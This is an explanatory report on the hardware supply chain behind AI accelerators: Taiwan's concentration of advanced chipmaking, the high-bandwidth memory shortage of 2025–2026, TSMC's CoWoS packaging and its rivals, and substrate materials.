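Some of these firms are easier to replace than ASML, despite their high market shares. Several companies already know how to etch a wafer, and a competitor with a small share can expand or improve. China's AMEC, for example, has made etching machines for TSMC's 7- and 5-nanometre processes, though not for the finest features. How hard a firm is to replace depends on whether another firm already makes a good enough machine for the same step, and how long it would need to make more.

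Equipment supply seems to have tightened during 2026. In July TSMC said it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion because it plans with toolmakers well in advance. But Wei said higher tool prices were one reason for raising the investment budget, and by October TSMC's finance chief was calling equipment supply tight. According to an analyst on TSMC's July call, ASML had just announced more EUV capacity for 2028.

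### How much leading-edge capacity is in Taiwan

Articles on AI and geopolitics often state that 92% of the world's most advanced chipmaking is in Taiwan. The figure comes from a chart in the Semiconductor Industry Association's 2021 report, which shows factory capacity in 2019 for processors made on processes below 10 nanometres. The other 8% was in South Korea. The data came from a database of chip factories kept by SEMI, another industry association. The Semiconductor Industry Association's summary for the report's release, *Study Identifies Benefits and Vulnerabilities of Global Semiconductor Supply Chain*, described this capacity as "currently" in the two places, and later writers have often kept the present tense.

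The 92% figure covered a small, new part of the industry. Processes below 10 nanometres made up only 2% of the world's chipmaking capacity in 2019, so Taiwan's share of them was less than 2% of the total. The cut-off also excluded Intel's 10-nanometre process, which packed transistors about as densely as TSMC's 7-nanometre one but was classed in the next category down because of its name.

Later estimates are lower:

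| Year measured | What the estimate covers | Taiwan's share | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Capacity below 10 nanometres | 92% | Semiconductor Industry Association |
| 2021 | Advanced processes | 71% | TrendForce |
| 2022 | Capacity below 10 nanometres | 69% | Semiconductor Industry Association |
| About 2023 | 16/14 nanometres and below | 68% | TrendForce |
| About 2023 | Processes that use EUV | 80% | TrendForce |

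*U.S. to Hold Over 20% of Advanced Semiconductor Capacity by 2030* (I-Connect007) gives the 2021 estimate, and *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* (van Gerven) gives the two for about 2023. The trade group's estimate of Taiwan's share fell from 92% to 69% in three years, but that doesn't mean Taiwan lost factories. South Korea's share rose from 8% to 31%, apparently in part because Samsung was expanding, and perhaps also because the two reports counted fabs differently.

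The EUV estimate is the most useful for accelerators, because the leading accelerators outside China are all made with EUV processes. The estimate is about three years old, and TSMC and Intel have since added EUV production in the United States. But TSMC has also kept expanding in Taiwan, so 70% to 80% is a reasonable working range for Taiwan's share of EUV capacity in late 2026. Taiwan's share of accelerator dies is probably higher, because the capacity estimates include Samsung and Intel fabs that make few accelerators.

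ABC News repeats another common claim, that TSMC produces over 90% of the world's most advanced chips. That figure covers the company's output from fabs in any country, while the 92% was Taiwan's share of capacity. As TSMC expands in Arizona, its own share could stay above 90% while Taiwan's falls.

### What a loss of Taiwanese production would mean

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon supplied about 97% of the computing capacity in Voronoi's count for the last quarter of 2025, and all four depend on TSMC. If production in Taiwan stopped, deliveries would begin to run out within weeks, because most unfinished accelerators would be stuck there in packaging and testing.

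Accelerators already in data centres would keep running, but the world's AI capacity would stop growing and then slowly shrink as chips failed. Companies that already owned a lot of capacity would gain an advantage over those still waiting for deliveries. Phones, PCs and ordinary servers would also run short.

The damage would depend on how long the disruption lasted. In *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*, Klingler-Vidra (2026) expects that even days or weeks without Taiwanese production would affect the supply and price of many products. A 2016 study by Barrot and Sauvagnat, cited by Akimitsu, supports this. It found that natural disasters at suppliers caused large losses for their customers, especially when the input was specific and hard to replace. A leading-edge processor die is such an input, since one foundry makes it to one customer's design.

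An earthquake might stop some fabs for days or weeks and spoil many of the wafers inside them. A blockade could last for months and stop production without damaging any fabs, because Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel. StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language account of TSMC's January 2026 earnings call, reports that the power supply in Taiwan was already managers' first concern when they were asked about power as a limit on AI. A war that destroyed the fabs would be far worse. TSMC says a new process now takes five to seven years from development to high-volume production. Rebuilding with a known process should be quicker, but every replacement fab would need EUV machines from the same supplier, and many of the experienced engineers would be in Taiwan.

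Overseas fabs reduce this risk, but more slowly than the investment announcements suggest. TSMC has promised $265 billion for Arizona, including $100 billion added in July 2026, but it has given no firm timetable for the additional money and says the pace will depend on the market. The trade group estimated in 2021 that a US fab costs 25% to 50% more over ten years than one in Asia, and that lower government subsidies account for a large part of the difference.

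Forecasts still leave about half of advanced capacity in Taiwan. In early 2025 TrendForce expected the island's share to fall to 58% by 2030. SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025) reports that by December TrendForce expected the United States to have about 28% by 2030. The Semiconductor Industry Association's 2024 report forecasts 47% for Taiwan and 28% for the United States in 2032. These forecasts depend on companies finishing fabs that they had only announced, and the 2024 report lists a fab in Magdeburg, Germany, that Intel has since cancelled.

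Capacity abroad could protect AI better than these shares suggest. Epoch AI estimates that accelerators used only about 12% of advanced processor dies in 2025, so a quarter of the world's advanced capacity could in principle produce every accelerator if phone and PC makers gave up their share of it. But the overseas fabs would need to run the right processes, and designers would need to have their chips ready for production there. TSMC usually starts its newest process in Taiwan. It began 2-nanometre production in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, while its second Arizona fab will open with 3 nanometres. The Stimson Center expects most advanced chips to come from Taiwan for the foreseeable future because of the island's cluster of suppliers and skilled workforce.

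Dies made in Arizona would also be little help in a blockade for as long as they have to go to Taiwan for packaging.

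## Tracing the high-bandwidth memory

The packaging plants in Taiwan also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), most of which comes from South Korea. HBM is a type of DRAM, the working memory in nearly every computer, which stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor. The main difference between HBM and laptop DRAM is that a processor can read HBM faster.

### Why text generation waits for memory

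A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the accelerator uses the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, in a series of multiplications and additions. The weights don't fit on the processor die, so the chip has to read them from memory again for every token.

Take a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each, or 70 gigabytes, on a single Nvidia H200, which reads 4,800 gigabytes per second:

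tokens per second ≤ memory speed ÷ size of weights = 4,800 ÷ 70 ≈ 69

Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition per token, so a token takes 140 billion operations. The H200 can do nearly 2,000 trillion operations per second, enough for 14,000 tokens. With one user, its arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and doubling their speed would barely speed up token generation.

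Operators improve on this by serving many users at once, because the chip can read a weight once and apply it to all their conversations. But each conversation needs its own memory for intermediate results, which save the model from reprocessing the whole text at every step. In a typical model of this size, these results take about 1.6 gigabytes for a conversation of 10,000 tokens, so the H200's 141 gigabytes can hold the weights and 44 conversations. Reading all of that takes 29 milliseconds, so the chip generates about 34 tokens per second for each user and 1,500 in total, which is still only a tenth of what its arithmetic speed would allow.

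Capacity therefore matters as well as speed. The B300 has twice the H200's memory but can hold three times as many conversations, about 136, because the weights take up the same 70 gigabytes on both. Many of the largest models use only some of their weights for each token. This raises the speed limit for a single user, but a chip serving many users still reads most of the weights.

| Nvidia accelerator | Memory | Memory speed | Limit for one user of the 70-gigabyte model |
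|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 48 tokens per second |
| H200 (2024) | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 69 |
| B300 (2025) | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 114 |
| Rubin (2026) | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | 314 |

The Rubin figures come from Nvidia's January 2026 announcement. Rubin has no more memory than the B300, but it uses HBM4, a new generation that is much faster than the B300's HBM3E. AMD gave its competing MI455X more memory, 432 gigabytes, with a bandwidth of 19.6 terabytes per second.

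Rubin's jump in speed is unusual. Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* reports on a Micron engineer's talk at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026. The slides showed computing performance growing about threefold every two years and HBM speed growing less than twofold. If both trends continue, accelerators will spend more of their time waiting for data.

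### How a stack is made, and how it fails

A memory maker starts with wafers of DRAM dies. It etches thousands of narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with copper, so that signals and power can pass through each die. It then grinds the wafer down from the back until the copper shows and adds tiny solder bumps to connect one die to the next. Finally, it tests the dies, cuts them apart and stacks the good ones on a base die, which passes signals between the memory and the accelerator.

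The makers bond the dies in a stack in different ways. SK Hynix melts the solder joints together and fills the gaps with liquid resin. It will keep this method for Rubin's memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling*. Samsung and Micron have mostly placed a film between the dies and pressed each one onto the die below under heat.

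The stack can be at most 775 microns tall. With sixteen memory dies and a base die, that leaves an average of 46 microns per layer, including joints, which is thinner than a typical human hair. Dies this thin warp easily, and a taller stack is harder to cool. *HBM을 더 똑똑하게” 삼성 vs “더 높게” SK…핫칩스서 격돌* (권, 2026) reports that SK Hynix was mass-producing HBM4 with twelve dies in August 2026 and that customers had begun testing its sixteen-die version. For stacks of twenty or more dies, SK Hynix plans to join the dies directly without bumps, which would leave room for thicker dies.

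A die can crack during grinding, a hole may not fill properly, or a bump may fail to connect. Because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack, small losses multiply. The makers keep their yields secret, but suppose that adding each die succeeds 99% of the time:

yield of a twelve-die stack = 0.99¹² ≈ 89%

If the yield is 99% per die, about 89% of twelve-die stacks work, compared with 85% of sixteen-die stacks. At 97% per die, the figures fall to 69% for twelve dies and 61% for sixteen. Spare connections make some faulty stacks usable, but a maker that moves to taller stacks may at first get less usable memory from the same number of wafers.

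### Three suppliers that can't easily replace one another

Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives these shares of HBM revenue:

| Quarter | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 64% | 15% | 21% |
| July to September 2025 | 56% | 23% | 21% |
| October to December 2025 | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| January to March 2026 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| April to June 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% |

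Samsung may since have taken the lead. The investment bank Bernstein estimates that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter of 2026 and SK Hynix sold $7.6 billion, according to *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026). Bernstein based these estimates on export statistics from the provinces where the two companies make and package their memory. This method is indirect, and SK Hynix's exports nearly doubled in September alone, so the ranking could depend on when a few large shipments left the country. The bank UBS expects the two companies to be almost level in 2027, with Samsung at 41% of HBM shipments by capacity and SK Hynix at 39%.

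These shares depend heavily on qualification, the tests a customer runs before it buys in volume. The supplier sends sample stacks, and the customer mounts them beside its own processor and checks their speed, heat and reliability. The tests can take many months. Samsung spent much of 2024 and 2025 trying to get its HBM3E through Nvidia's tests, which helps explain its 15% share in mid-2025.

In June 2026, TrendForce said that SK Hynix had trouble aligning the data signals in its HBM4, which delayed customers' approval and pushed full production back to the third quarter. Samsung had begun shipping HBM4 in February. *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) reports that Samsung expected HBM4 to bring in more than 60% of its HBM revenue in the second half of the year. But HBM4 can't explain all of Samsung's gain in the second quarter, because most of the industry's HBM revenue still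 came from HBM3E.

Memory makers used to produce the base die on their own DRAM processes, but the HBM4 base die needs faster and more complex circuits. SK Hynix has turned to TSMC to make it. Samsung uses its own foundry business, according to company results cited in *Inside the AI Bottleneck*, by the chip distributor Fusion Worldwide. Micron kept the HBM4 base die in-house but plans to use TSMC for the next version.

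Some customers want to move the memory controller, the circuit that manages reading and writing, from the processor into the base die. Samsung, which sells the memory stacks, says the controller takes up 5% to 10% of the processor's area and that using this space for computing would improve performance by 10% to 20%. The change would also make stacks less interchangeable, since one with a base die made for Google's accelerators might not work with Nvidia's.

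SK Hynix had half of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. If it stopped production, Samsung and Micron would have to double their output to replace it, and neither has the spare capacity. SK Hynix and Samsung together had 83% of revenue, and much of their production is in three adjoining provinces of South Korea, which is still formally at war with North Korea.

Micron is American, but it makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan. All three HBM suppliers buy EUV machines from ASML for their newest DRAM. A blockade of Taiwan would also cut off memory stacked in Korea if TSMC makes its base die. An analyst can reasonably count three suppliers when assessing a price rise or a production fault at one company, but should count locations and shared inputs when assessing a war or an earthquake.

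### What HBM takes from other memory

HBM is made in the same kind of fab as ordinary DRAM, so makers have to divide their wafers between the two. Micron estimates that HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as DDR5, the standard memory for PCs and servers. An HBM4 die has 256 banks (blocks of memory that can work at the same time), compared with 32 in DDR5, and the extra wiring, power supply and vertical connections take up space. A Micron engineer said newer generations weren't narrowing the gap.

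AI data centres affect laptop makers because HBM takes up wafer area that could be used for DDR5. A rack of 72 B300s holds 20.7 terabytes of HBM. The same wafer area could have made about 62 terabytes of DDR5, enough for nearly 3,900 laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

*The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that all three makers acknowledge favouring HBM. By July 2026, however, Samsung and SK Hynix were reportedly giving any flexible capacity to DDR5 and other ordinary memory while keeping the HBM volumes they had promised (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix prioritize DDR5 as margins near HBM levels*). Chiang (2026), in *DRAM price surge tests South Korean memory makers' HBM4 push*, describes Korean reports that SK Hynix had slowed the conversion of production lines to HBM4. Its qualification problems were one reason, and prices were probably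 another.

HBM needs three times the wafer area of DDR5 per gigabyte, so it has to sell for about three times as much per gigabyte to earn the same revenue per wafer. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* puts HBM near price parity with ordinary DRAM. Tom's Hardware's report on the Micron talk gives a price ratio of five, which would make HBM earn more per wafer, but that figure probably dates from before the price surge. Ordinary DRAM then cost 20 to 30 cents per gigabit (an eighth of a gigabyte), so HBM at five times the price would have cost $1 to $1.50. By the third quarter of 2026, the average for all DRAM was $1.90 per gigabit.

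HBM prices fell over the year to mid-2026 because HBM3E got cheaper and HBM4 was late, according to Counterpoint data reported in ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26*. This seems to have hurt SK Hynix, the company that had committed most heavily to HBM. Its share of all DRAM revenue dropped from 39% to 25% in a year, before recovering to 29% in the third quarter. The price of HBM has to rise for manufacturers to shift wafers back to it. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027.

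As well as taking memory from phones and PCs, AI data centres use a great deal of ordinary DRAM themselves. AI agents carry out long tasks by running other programs, which puts more work on ordinary processors. 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026) reports Counterpoint's finding that AI data centres now install one ordinary processor for every two GPUs, up from one for every four. Each ordinary processor in a Vera Rubin rack has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, about three times as much as in the previous generation. The rack has 36 of these processors, giving it 54 terabytes of ordinary memory and only about 21 of HBM. An estimate of AI's memory needs based on HBM alone would miss more than 70% of that rack's memory capacity.

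### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

HBM was already scarce in 2025, and Epoch AI says supply tightened in the first quarter. New export controls had stopped sales to Chinese buyers, but demand from the big US chip designers grew fast enough to absorb nearly all the supply by the second half of the year. Some customers have offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

Ordinary DRAM followed. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* reports that the contract price of a common DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. Contract prices for ordinary DRAM as a whole changed as follows, with TrendForce's forecasts from the fourth quarter of 2026 onward:

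| Quarter | Change from previous quarter |
|---|---|
| Q1 2026 | +90% to 95% |
| Q2 2026 | +58% to 63% |
| Q3 2026 | +13% to 18% |
| Q4 2026 (forecast) | +10% to 15% |
| Q1 2027 (forecast) | +5% to 10% |
| Q2 2027 (forecast) | +3% to 8% |
| Q3 and Q4 2027 (forecast) | +0% to 5% each |

At the middle of each forecast range, prices at the end of 2026 would be about four times as high as a year earlier. Tom's Hardware attributes the slowdown in price rises since the summer to electronics makers that could no longer pass the cost on to their customers, so it doesn't mean supply has caught up. Price caps in long-term contracts also limit the rises. They cover about half of all purchases, according to TrendForce, as reported in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026). The forecasts are uncertain. On 6 November TrendForce expected price rises to speed up in early 2027, but twelve days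 later it forecast the smaller increases shown above.

DRAM revenue reached $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 24.5% more than in the second. Counterpoint, whose count is similar, put the rise over a year at 369%. The amount of memory shipped grew by about 4%, which appears to be growth over a single quarter, although press reports often set it beside the annual rise in revenue. Together, the quarterly figures suggest that average prices rose by about 20% in three months, and that most of the growth in revenue came from higher prices.

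Makers of consumer devices have suffered most. Phone and PC shipments fell by about 20%. In February HP said that DRAM made up 35% of the cost of building a PC, about double the share a quarter earlier. PC makers may get even less memory in 2027 because suppliers are still moving capacity to servers, according to 蘇 (2026) in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*.

Cloud companies can pay more, but their money now buys less. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash storage will take 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It also forecasts that their total capital spending will rise by 50% in 2027. Together, these figures imply that spending on everything except memory would fall by about 9%. That looks extreme, and memory bought inside finished servers is hard to separate out, but even a smaller shift toward memory would make capital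 spending a poor guide to how much computing capacity these companies are adding.

### New factories and the fear of a glut

A memory fab takes at least two years to build and equip, according to *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI. Counterpoint expects most of the important new fabs to start production only in 2028. SK Hynix's large site at Yongin could add supply from that year. CSIS thought the company's new plants in South Korea and the United States were unlikely to ease shortages before late 2027.

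To expand more quickly, Micron signed a letter of intent in January 2026 to buy an existing fab at Tongluo in Taiwan for $1.8 billion, a purchase that TrendForce thought could raise supply in 2027, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*.

An announced memory factory adds to HBM supply only after the building is finished, the machines are installed and yields have risen. HBM also requires equipment for drilling, thinning and stacking, and a customer has to qualify the finished stacks. Even then, the owner may decide that DDR5 is more profitable, as Samsung and SK Hynix did with their flexible capacity in 2026. A forecast of accelerator production should use the date when qualified stacks will ship and the share of wafers promised to HBM. Press releases about new factories seldom include either.

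Memory makers have reasons to build cautiously. When memory is scarce, prices soar and every maker expands, but the new fabs open at about the same time two or three years later, and prices collapse. The makers keep producing because they have already paid for the fabs and still benefit from any price above the running cost. SK Hynix had an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023, three years before its current record profits. Ben Bajarin, an analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*, said that "everybody's very concerned about overcapacity".

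Investors have also begun to worry. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reports that a rally in memory shares had stalled by July 2026. CIGI also mentions reports of hoarding by businesses ranging from street traders to large manufacturers. Hoarding makes demand look higher than it is, and the effect reverses when buyers start to use up their stocks.

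The makers counter that contracts have changed the business. SK Hynix has long-term agreements with 14 major customers. In *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, Hsiao (2026) sees the old boom-and-bust pattern giving way, at least for now. TechInsights thinks such agreements could steady prices. IDC (2026), a market research firm, says the large producers are deliberately limiting growth in volume, and it expects shortages of some kinds of memory to last beyond 2027.

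These contracts have not yet been through a downturn. Some keep the price within a range, which would protect the makers if the market fell, but only if customers honoured the terms when they could buy cheaper memory elsewhere. Having 14 large customers reduces the makers' risk less if most of those customers depend on the same AI boom.

Most of the shortage forecasts cover 2027 and the warnings of a glut start in 2028, so they don't really conflict. A glut would make accelerators cheaper to build for a while. Memory makers would also cancel factories, as they have after earlier booms, which would lead to the next shortage.

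## Tracing the packaging that joins processor and memory

An ordinary chip package protects one die and connects it to a circuit board. An accelerator needs more from its package because its designers want a larger processor than a factory can print in one piece, and its memory has to sit within a few millimetres of the processor.

A die can be no larger than the field, the area a lithography machine exposes at once, which TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* puts at about 830 square millimetres. A designer who wants more silicon has to join several dies with enough wires for them to work almost like one.

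Memory needs even more wires. Each of the B300's eight HBM stacks has 1,024 data lines, compared with 64 on a standard DDR5 module, so the package needs over 8,000 for memory alone. That many wires fit only if they are very thin, and thin wires carry fast signals well only over short distances. In one cheaper kind of packaging, wires are 6 to 10 microns wide, according to *CarbonPATH* (2026), a study of multi-die AI chips. Wires on silicon can be about a tenth as wide.

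### How CoWoS works

TSMC begins with the interposer, the thin layer that holds the wiring between the dies. In the original version, CoWoS-S, the interposer is silicon with several levels of copper wiring and no transistors. Copper-filled holes carry power and signals through to its underside.

An interposer doesn't need the newest equipment. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (2025) describes Occamy, a research processor whose two processor dies and memory sit on an interposer that GlobalFoundries made with 65-nanometre technology, which is about twenty years old. Interposers therefore don't compete with processors for EUV machines. They can also be larger than one field, because a lithography machine can stitch neighbouring fields together by printing them so that their wires meet. *ZettaLith* (2025), a proposal for a very large accelerator, treats stitching as well established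 at TSMC.

Large silicon interposers are expensive, however. TSMC's interposers grew from 1 reticle field to 3.3 over about a decade. The company then shifted its development work to CoWoS-L, which uses small silicon bridges only where the dies need dense wiring and cheaper material for the rest of the interposer.

TSMC next places the tested processor dies and memory stacks on the interposers, which are still part of a wafer. Heat melts tiny solder bumps that connect each part to the wiring. Resin fills the gaps, and a moulding compound holds the parts in place. TSMC then thins the wafer from the back, adds larger bumps and cuts it into units. TSMC or a contractor solders each unit to a substrate, a small circuit board with many layers, and adds a lid that conducts heat away. The finished package then goes through a final test.

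### The cost of a late failure

A fault costs far more at the end of this process than at the beginning. Take an accelerator like the B300, with two processor dies and eight memory stacks, and suppose that a processor wafer costs $18,000. If 43 of its 65 dies work, as in the earlier example, each good die costs about $420. The 288 gigabytes of memory cost about $4,400 at the average DRAM price for the third quarter of 2026. Assume another $1,000 for the interposer, substrate and assembly:

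loss from one failed package ≈ 2 × $420 + $4,400 + $1,000 ≈ $6,200

A bad die wastes only about $280 of processing if engineers find it while it is still on the wafer. After bonding, they usually can't recover the good parts bonded to it.

Testing the parts beforehand reduces the losses, but some bad parts pass. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) allows for this in its model of packaging yield, and also multiplies the yield of joining the dies to the interposer by the yield of joining the interposer to the substrate. If one in 200 parts is bad despite passing its test, about 5% of packages with ten parts will fail even when every joint is perfect:

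share of packages that fail = 1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 5%

TSMC does better than this, with yields of 98% to 99% on its packages of 5.5 fields, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). The figure comes from TSMC's own head of advanced packaging, Jun He, but customers would soon notice if it were far off. Even at 98%, a run of 100,000 accelerators like the B300 would lose 2,000 packages, containing 4,000 processor dies and 16,000 memory stacks. During a memory shortage, losing the stacks matters more than losing the money because the designer may be unable to buy replacements.

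### Bigger packages, fewer per wafer

In October 2026, Wei said TSMC was mass-producing five-field packages and developing nine- and fourteen-field versions, according to 张. The fourteen-field package should hold about ten large processor dies and 20 memory stacks. Focus Taiwan, the English-language service of Taiwan's Central News Agency, reports that TSMC plans to produce it in 2028 and a larger package with 24 stacks in 2029.

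Packages are rectangular and wafers are round, so large packages leave more of the wafer's edge unused. The figures below assume 830 square millimetres per field, a wafer 300 millimetres across and roughly square packages with no gaps between them.

| Package size | Area | Whole packages per wafer | Share of wafer used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 fields | 4,150 mm² | about 12 | 70% |
| 9 fields | 7,470 mm² | about 5 | 53% |
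| 14 fields | 11,620 mm² | about 3 | 49% |

Moving from five fields to fourteen reduces the number of packages per wafer by three-quarters, from twelve to three. Computing capacity falls much less, because each package holds more dies. The total area the packages cover falls by 30%, from 60 fields to 42. An analyst who converts packaging wafers into accelerators has to use the right package size for each product, and should then count computing capacity instead of packages.

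Larger packages are also harder to make. A package with ten parts needs eleven joining steps, including the one to the substrate. If 98% of these packages work and every step is equally likely to fail, a package with 30 parts and 31 steps has a yield of 0.98^(31/11), or about 94%. About three times as many packages fail, and each failure wastes two and a half times as many memory stacks.

TSMC is also developing packages that take up most of a wafer. SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site, describes versions with over 40 fields and the equivalent of 64 memory stacks.

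### Alternatives to CoWoS

The easiest way to increase packaging capacity is to contract out part of the work. ASE of Taiwan, the largest contractor, and Amkor of the United States can attach finished interposer units to substrates and test them, which frees TSMC's staff and floor space for the earlier steps. This can't relieve a shortage of interposers, however. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* that tight capacity at TSMC was pushing demand towards such firms in July 2026, and in *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* that packaging contractors were raising their prices by the end of that month.

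Intel offers a more complete alternative. Its EMIB method builds small silicon bridges into the substrate, so it needs no separate interposer. EMIB-T, a newer version, also carries power and signals vertically through the bridges. Intel told customers in 2026 that EMIB-T supported systems of more than six fields, and would support more than eight that year and more than twelve by 2028. Intel was describing what its technology allows, whereas Wei was talking about volume production when he said in October that he knew of no other company able to make five-field packages, so the two claims need not conflict.

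EMIB-T reportedly had a yield of about 90% in May. At a cost of $6,200 per attempt, failures would add about $690 to each good accelerator, compared with about $130 at TSMC's 98% yield. Customers might accept the extra cost to avoid a year's wait, but losing a tenth of their memory in failed packages would be harder to accept. Yields usually improve as production grows, so this gap could narrow.

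The Taiwanese commentary *台積電（TSMC）的護城河從製程精度轉為封裝面積* (黃, 2026) argues that most of customers' announced moves to Intel and Samsung are meant to show that they have spread their risk. It considers Samsung's packaging competitive but behind TSMC's in production experience and design software. It also argues that testing a design and moving it into volume production takes at least two to three years. Engineers have to plan the positions of a die's connections around the package, so a customer in a shortage can use a second packaging supplier more easily for its next product than for its current one.

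TSMC has reason to welcome the competition. In July, Wei said its packaging capacity was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth", according to TSMC's transcript. Most of TSMC's business is making wafers, and a rival that packages TSMC's dies can help it sell more wafers.

Panels could reduce the waste at the edge. TSMC's version, CoPoS (chip-on-panel-on-substrate), replaces the round wafer with a rectangular sheet. 黃 expects it to start in 2028 with panels of 310 by 310 millimetres and to raise the share of area used from about 45% to over 80%. The 45% looks low for today's five-field packages, though it is close to the table's result for fourteen fields. The first panels have only 36% more area than a wafer, but they could hold about six fourteen-field packages, twice as many, if the packages had the right proportions.

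Large, thin panels can bend when heated, so TSMC plans to hold the first ones flat on temporary sheets of glass. Toolmakers also have to adapt machines they designed for round wafers. In July Wei said the lower-cost alternative to CoWoS needed about another year to mature, so panels are unlikely to add much to the supply of accelerators before 2028.

TSMC has expanded its existing method, CoWoS, quickly in the meantime. Jun He said that CoWoS capacity had nearly doubled in each of the past three years, and that supply was getting "very close" to demand. He spoke less than four weeks after Wei described packaging as a limit on customers, so the two accounts differ at least in emphasis. Packaging is cheaper to expand than processor manufacture. TSMC spends only 10% to 20% of its investment budget on packaging, testing, masks and some other items. Packaging machines take at least seven to nine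 months to arrive, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). That is slow for a customer waiting for chips but much faster than building a fab.

### Where packaging takes place

Most accelerators outside China are still packaged in Taiwan, and processor wafers made in Arizona are almost certainly still shipped there for packaging. TSMC's expanded plans for Arizona include packaging plants, but in July 2026 Wei still described these as future projects.

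Amkor and Intel could shorten the journey from fab to packaging plant. Amkor has been building a packaging and testing campus in Arizona, and in 2025 it planned to begin production there in early 2028. Intel already has an advanced packaging plant in New Mexico. In principle, Intel could package dies from TSMC's Arizona fab there instead of sending them to Asia, but only for products whose designers had adapted them to Intel's method.

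A packaging plant in the United States would remove one dependence on Taiwan, but it would still need memory stacks, most of them from South Korea, and substrates, many of them from Japan or Taiwan. If it ran out of either, it would have to stop, even with plenty of finished processor dies.

### Beneath the chip

The substrate connects the closely spaced bumps under the interposer to the much larger solder balls that attach to a server's circuit board. Manufacturers start with a core of resin-soaked glass cloth. They press insulating film onto both sides, drill tiny holes with a laser and add copper wiring, then repeat the process for each layer. Japan's Ibiden and Taiwan's Unimicron are among the largest makers of substrates for accelerators.

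Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company best known for the flavour enhancer MSG, makes nearly all the insulating film for advanced processors. The film came out of the company's work in chemistry and is so common that the industry calls boards made with it "ABF substrates", after Ajinomoto Build-up Film. Demand for the film grows faster than the number of accelerators because packages are getting bigger. A substrate with twice the area and ten layers of film on each side instead of eight needs two and a half times as much film.

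The glass cloth helps keep the substrate flat. Silicon expands by about 3 millionths of its length for each degree of heating, while an ordinary circuit board expands by about 15 millionths. Over a width of 70 millimetres, the board would shrink 0.17 millimetres more than the silicon as they cooled by 200 degrees after soldering. That is about the distance between neighbouring solder joints, so the package could bend or the joints could crack. Cloth made from a special glass that expands about half as much as ordinary glass reduces the difference. Most of this cloth comes from the Japanese company Nittobo, and few other firms can make it thin and even enough for large substrates.

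Japan's Advantest and the US company Teradyne make most of the machines that test complex processors. These testers send signals through a chip and compare its responses with the correct ones. More complicated chips take longer to test, so if a factory doubles its output and each test takes twice as long, it needs four times as many testers. In July, Wei said that testers were in short supply and that TSMC was spending more on them because some customers' products needed more testing.

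### Why the shortages last

Several of these supplies ran short at the same time in 2026. In June, Taiwanese AI suppliers warned of bottlenecks in memory, advanced packaging and the analysis of semiconductor materials, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan AI firms warn of new supply chain bottlenecks amid demand boom* (2026). In August, Jun He said that substrates and memory were likely to be in short supply for the next few years.

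Substrates can run short because manufacturers lack film, glass cloth or machines. Wu (2026) reports in *AI chip upgrades shift substrate supply bottleneck from upstream materials to equipment* that by September the main constraint was moving from materials to equipment. More glass cloth would then increase substrate output only slightly until manufacturers had the machines to process it.

Small suppliers have much less to gain from expansion than their customers do. Suppose the film in one accelerator sells for $10 and the accelerator for $30,000. If a film shortage prevents the production of 100,000 accelerators, their designer loses $3 billion in sales and the film maker loses $1 million. The designer would pay twice as much for the film, but a higher price for a year or two may not persuade the film maker to build a factory that will run for decades.

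Suppliers also remember the last boom. Substrates ran short during the pandemic, when people bought more computers, and manufacturers expanded. PC sales then fell, and some of the new capacity sat idle. Cloth makers find the present boom especially hard to judge because their cloth passes through several companies before it reaches an accelerator designer, and any of those companies may be hoarding. Even companies that sell directly to TSMC can be unsure how much they will sell. In July 2026, makers of packaging equipment were still waiting for TSMC to decide how to divide its orders among them.

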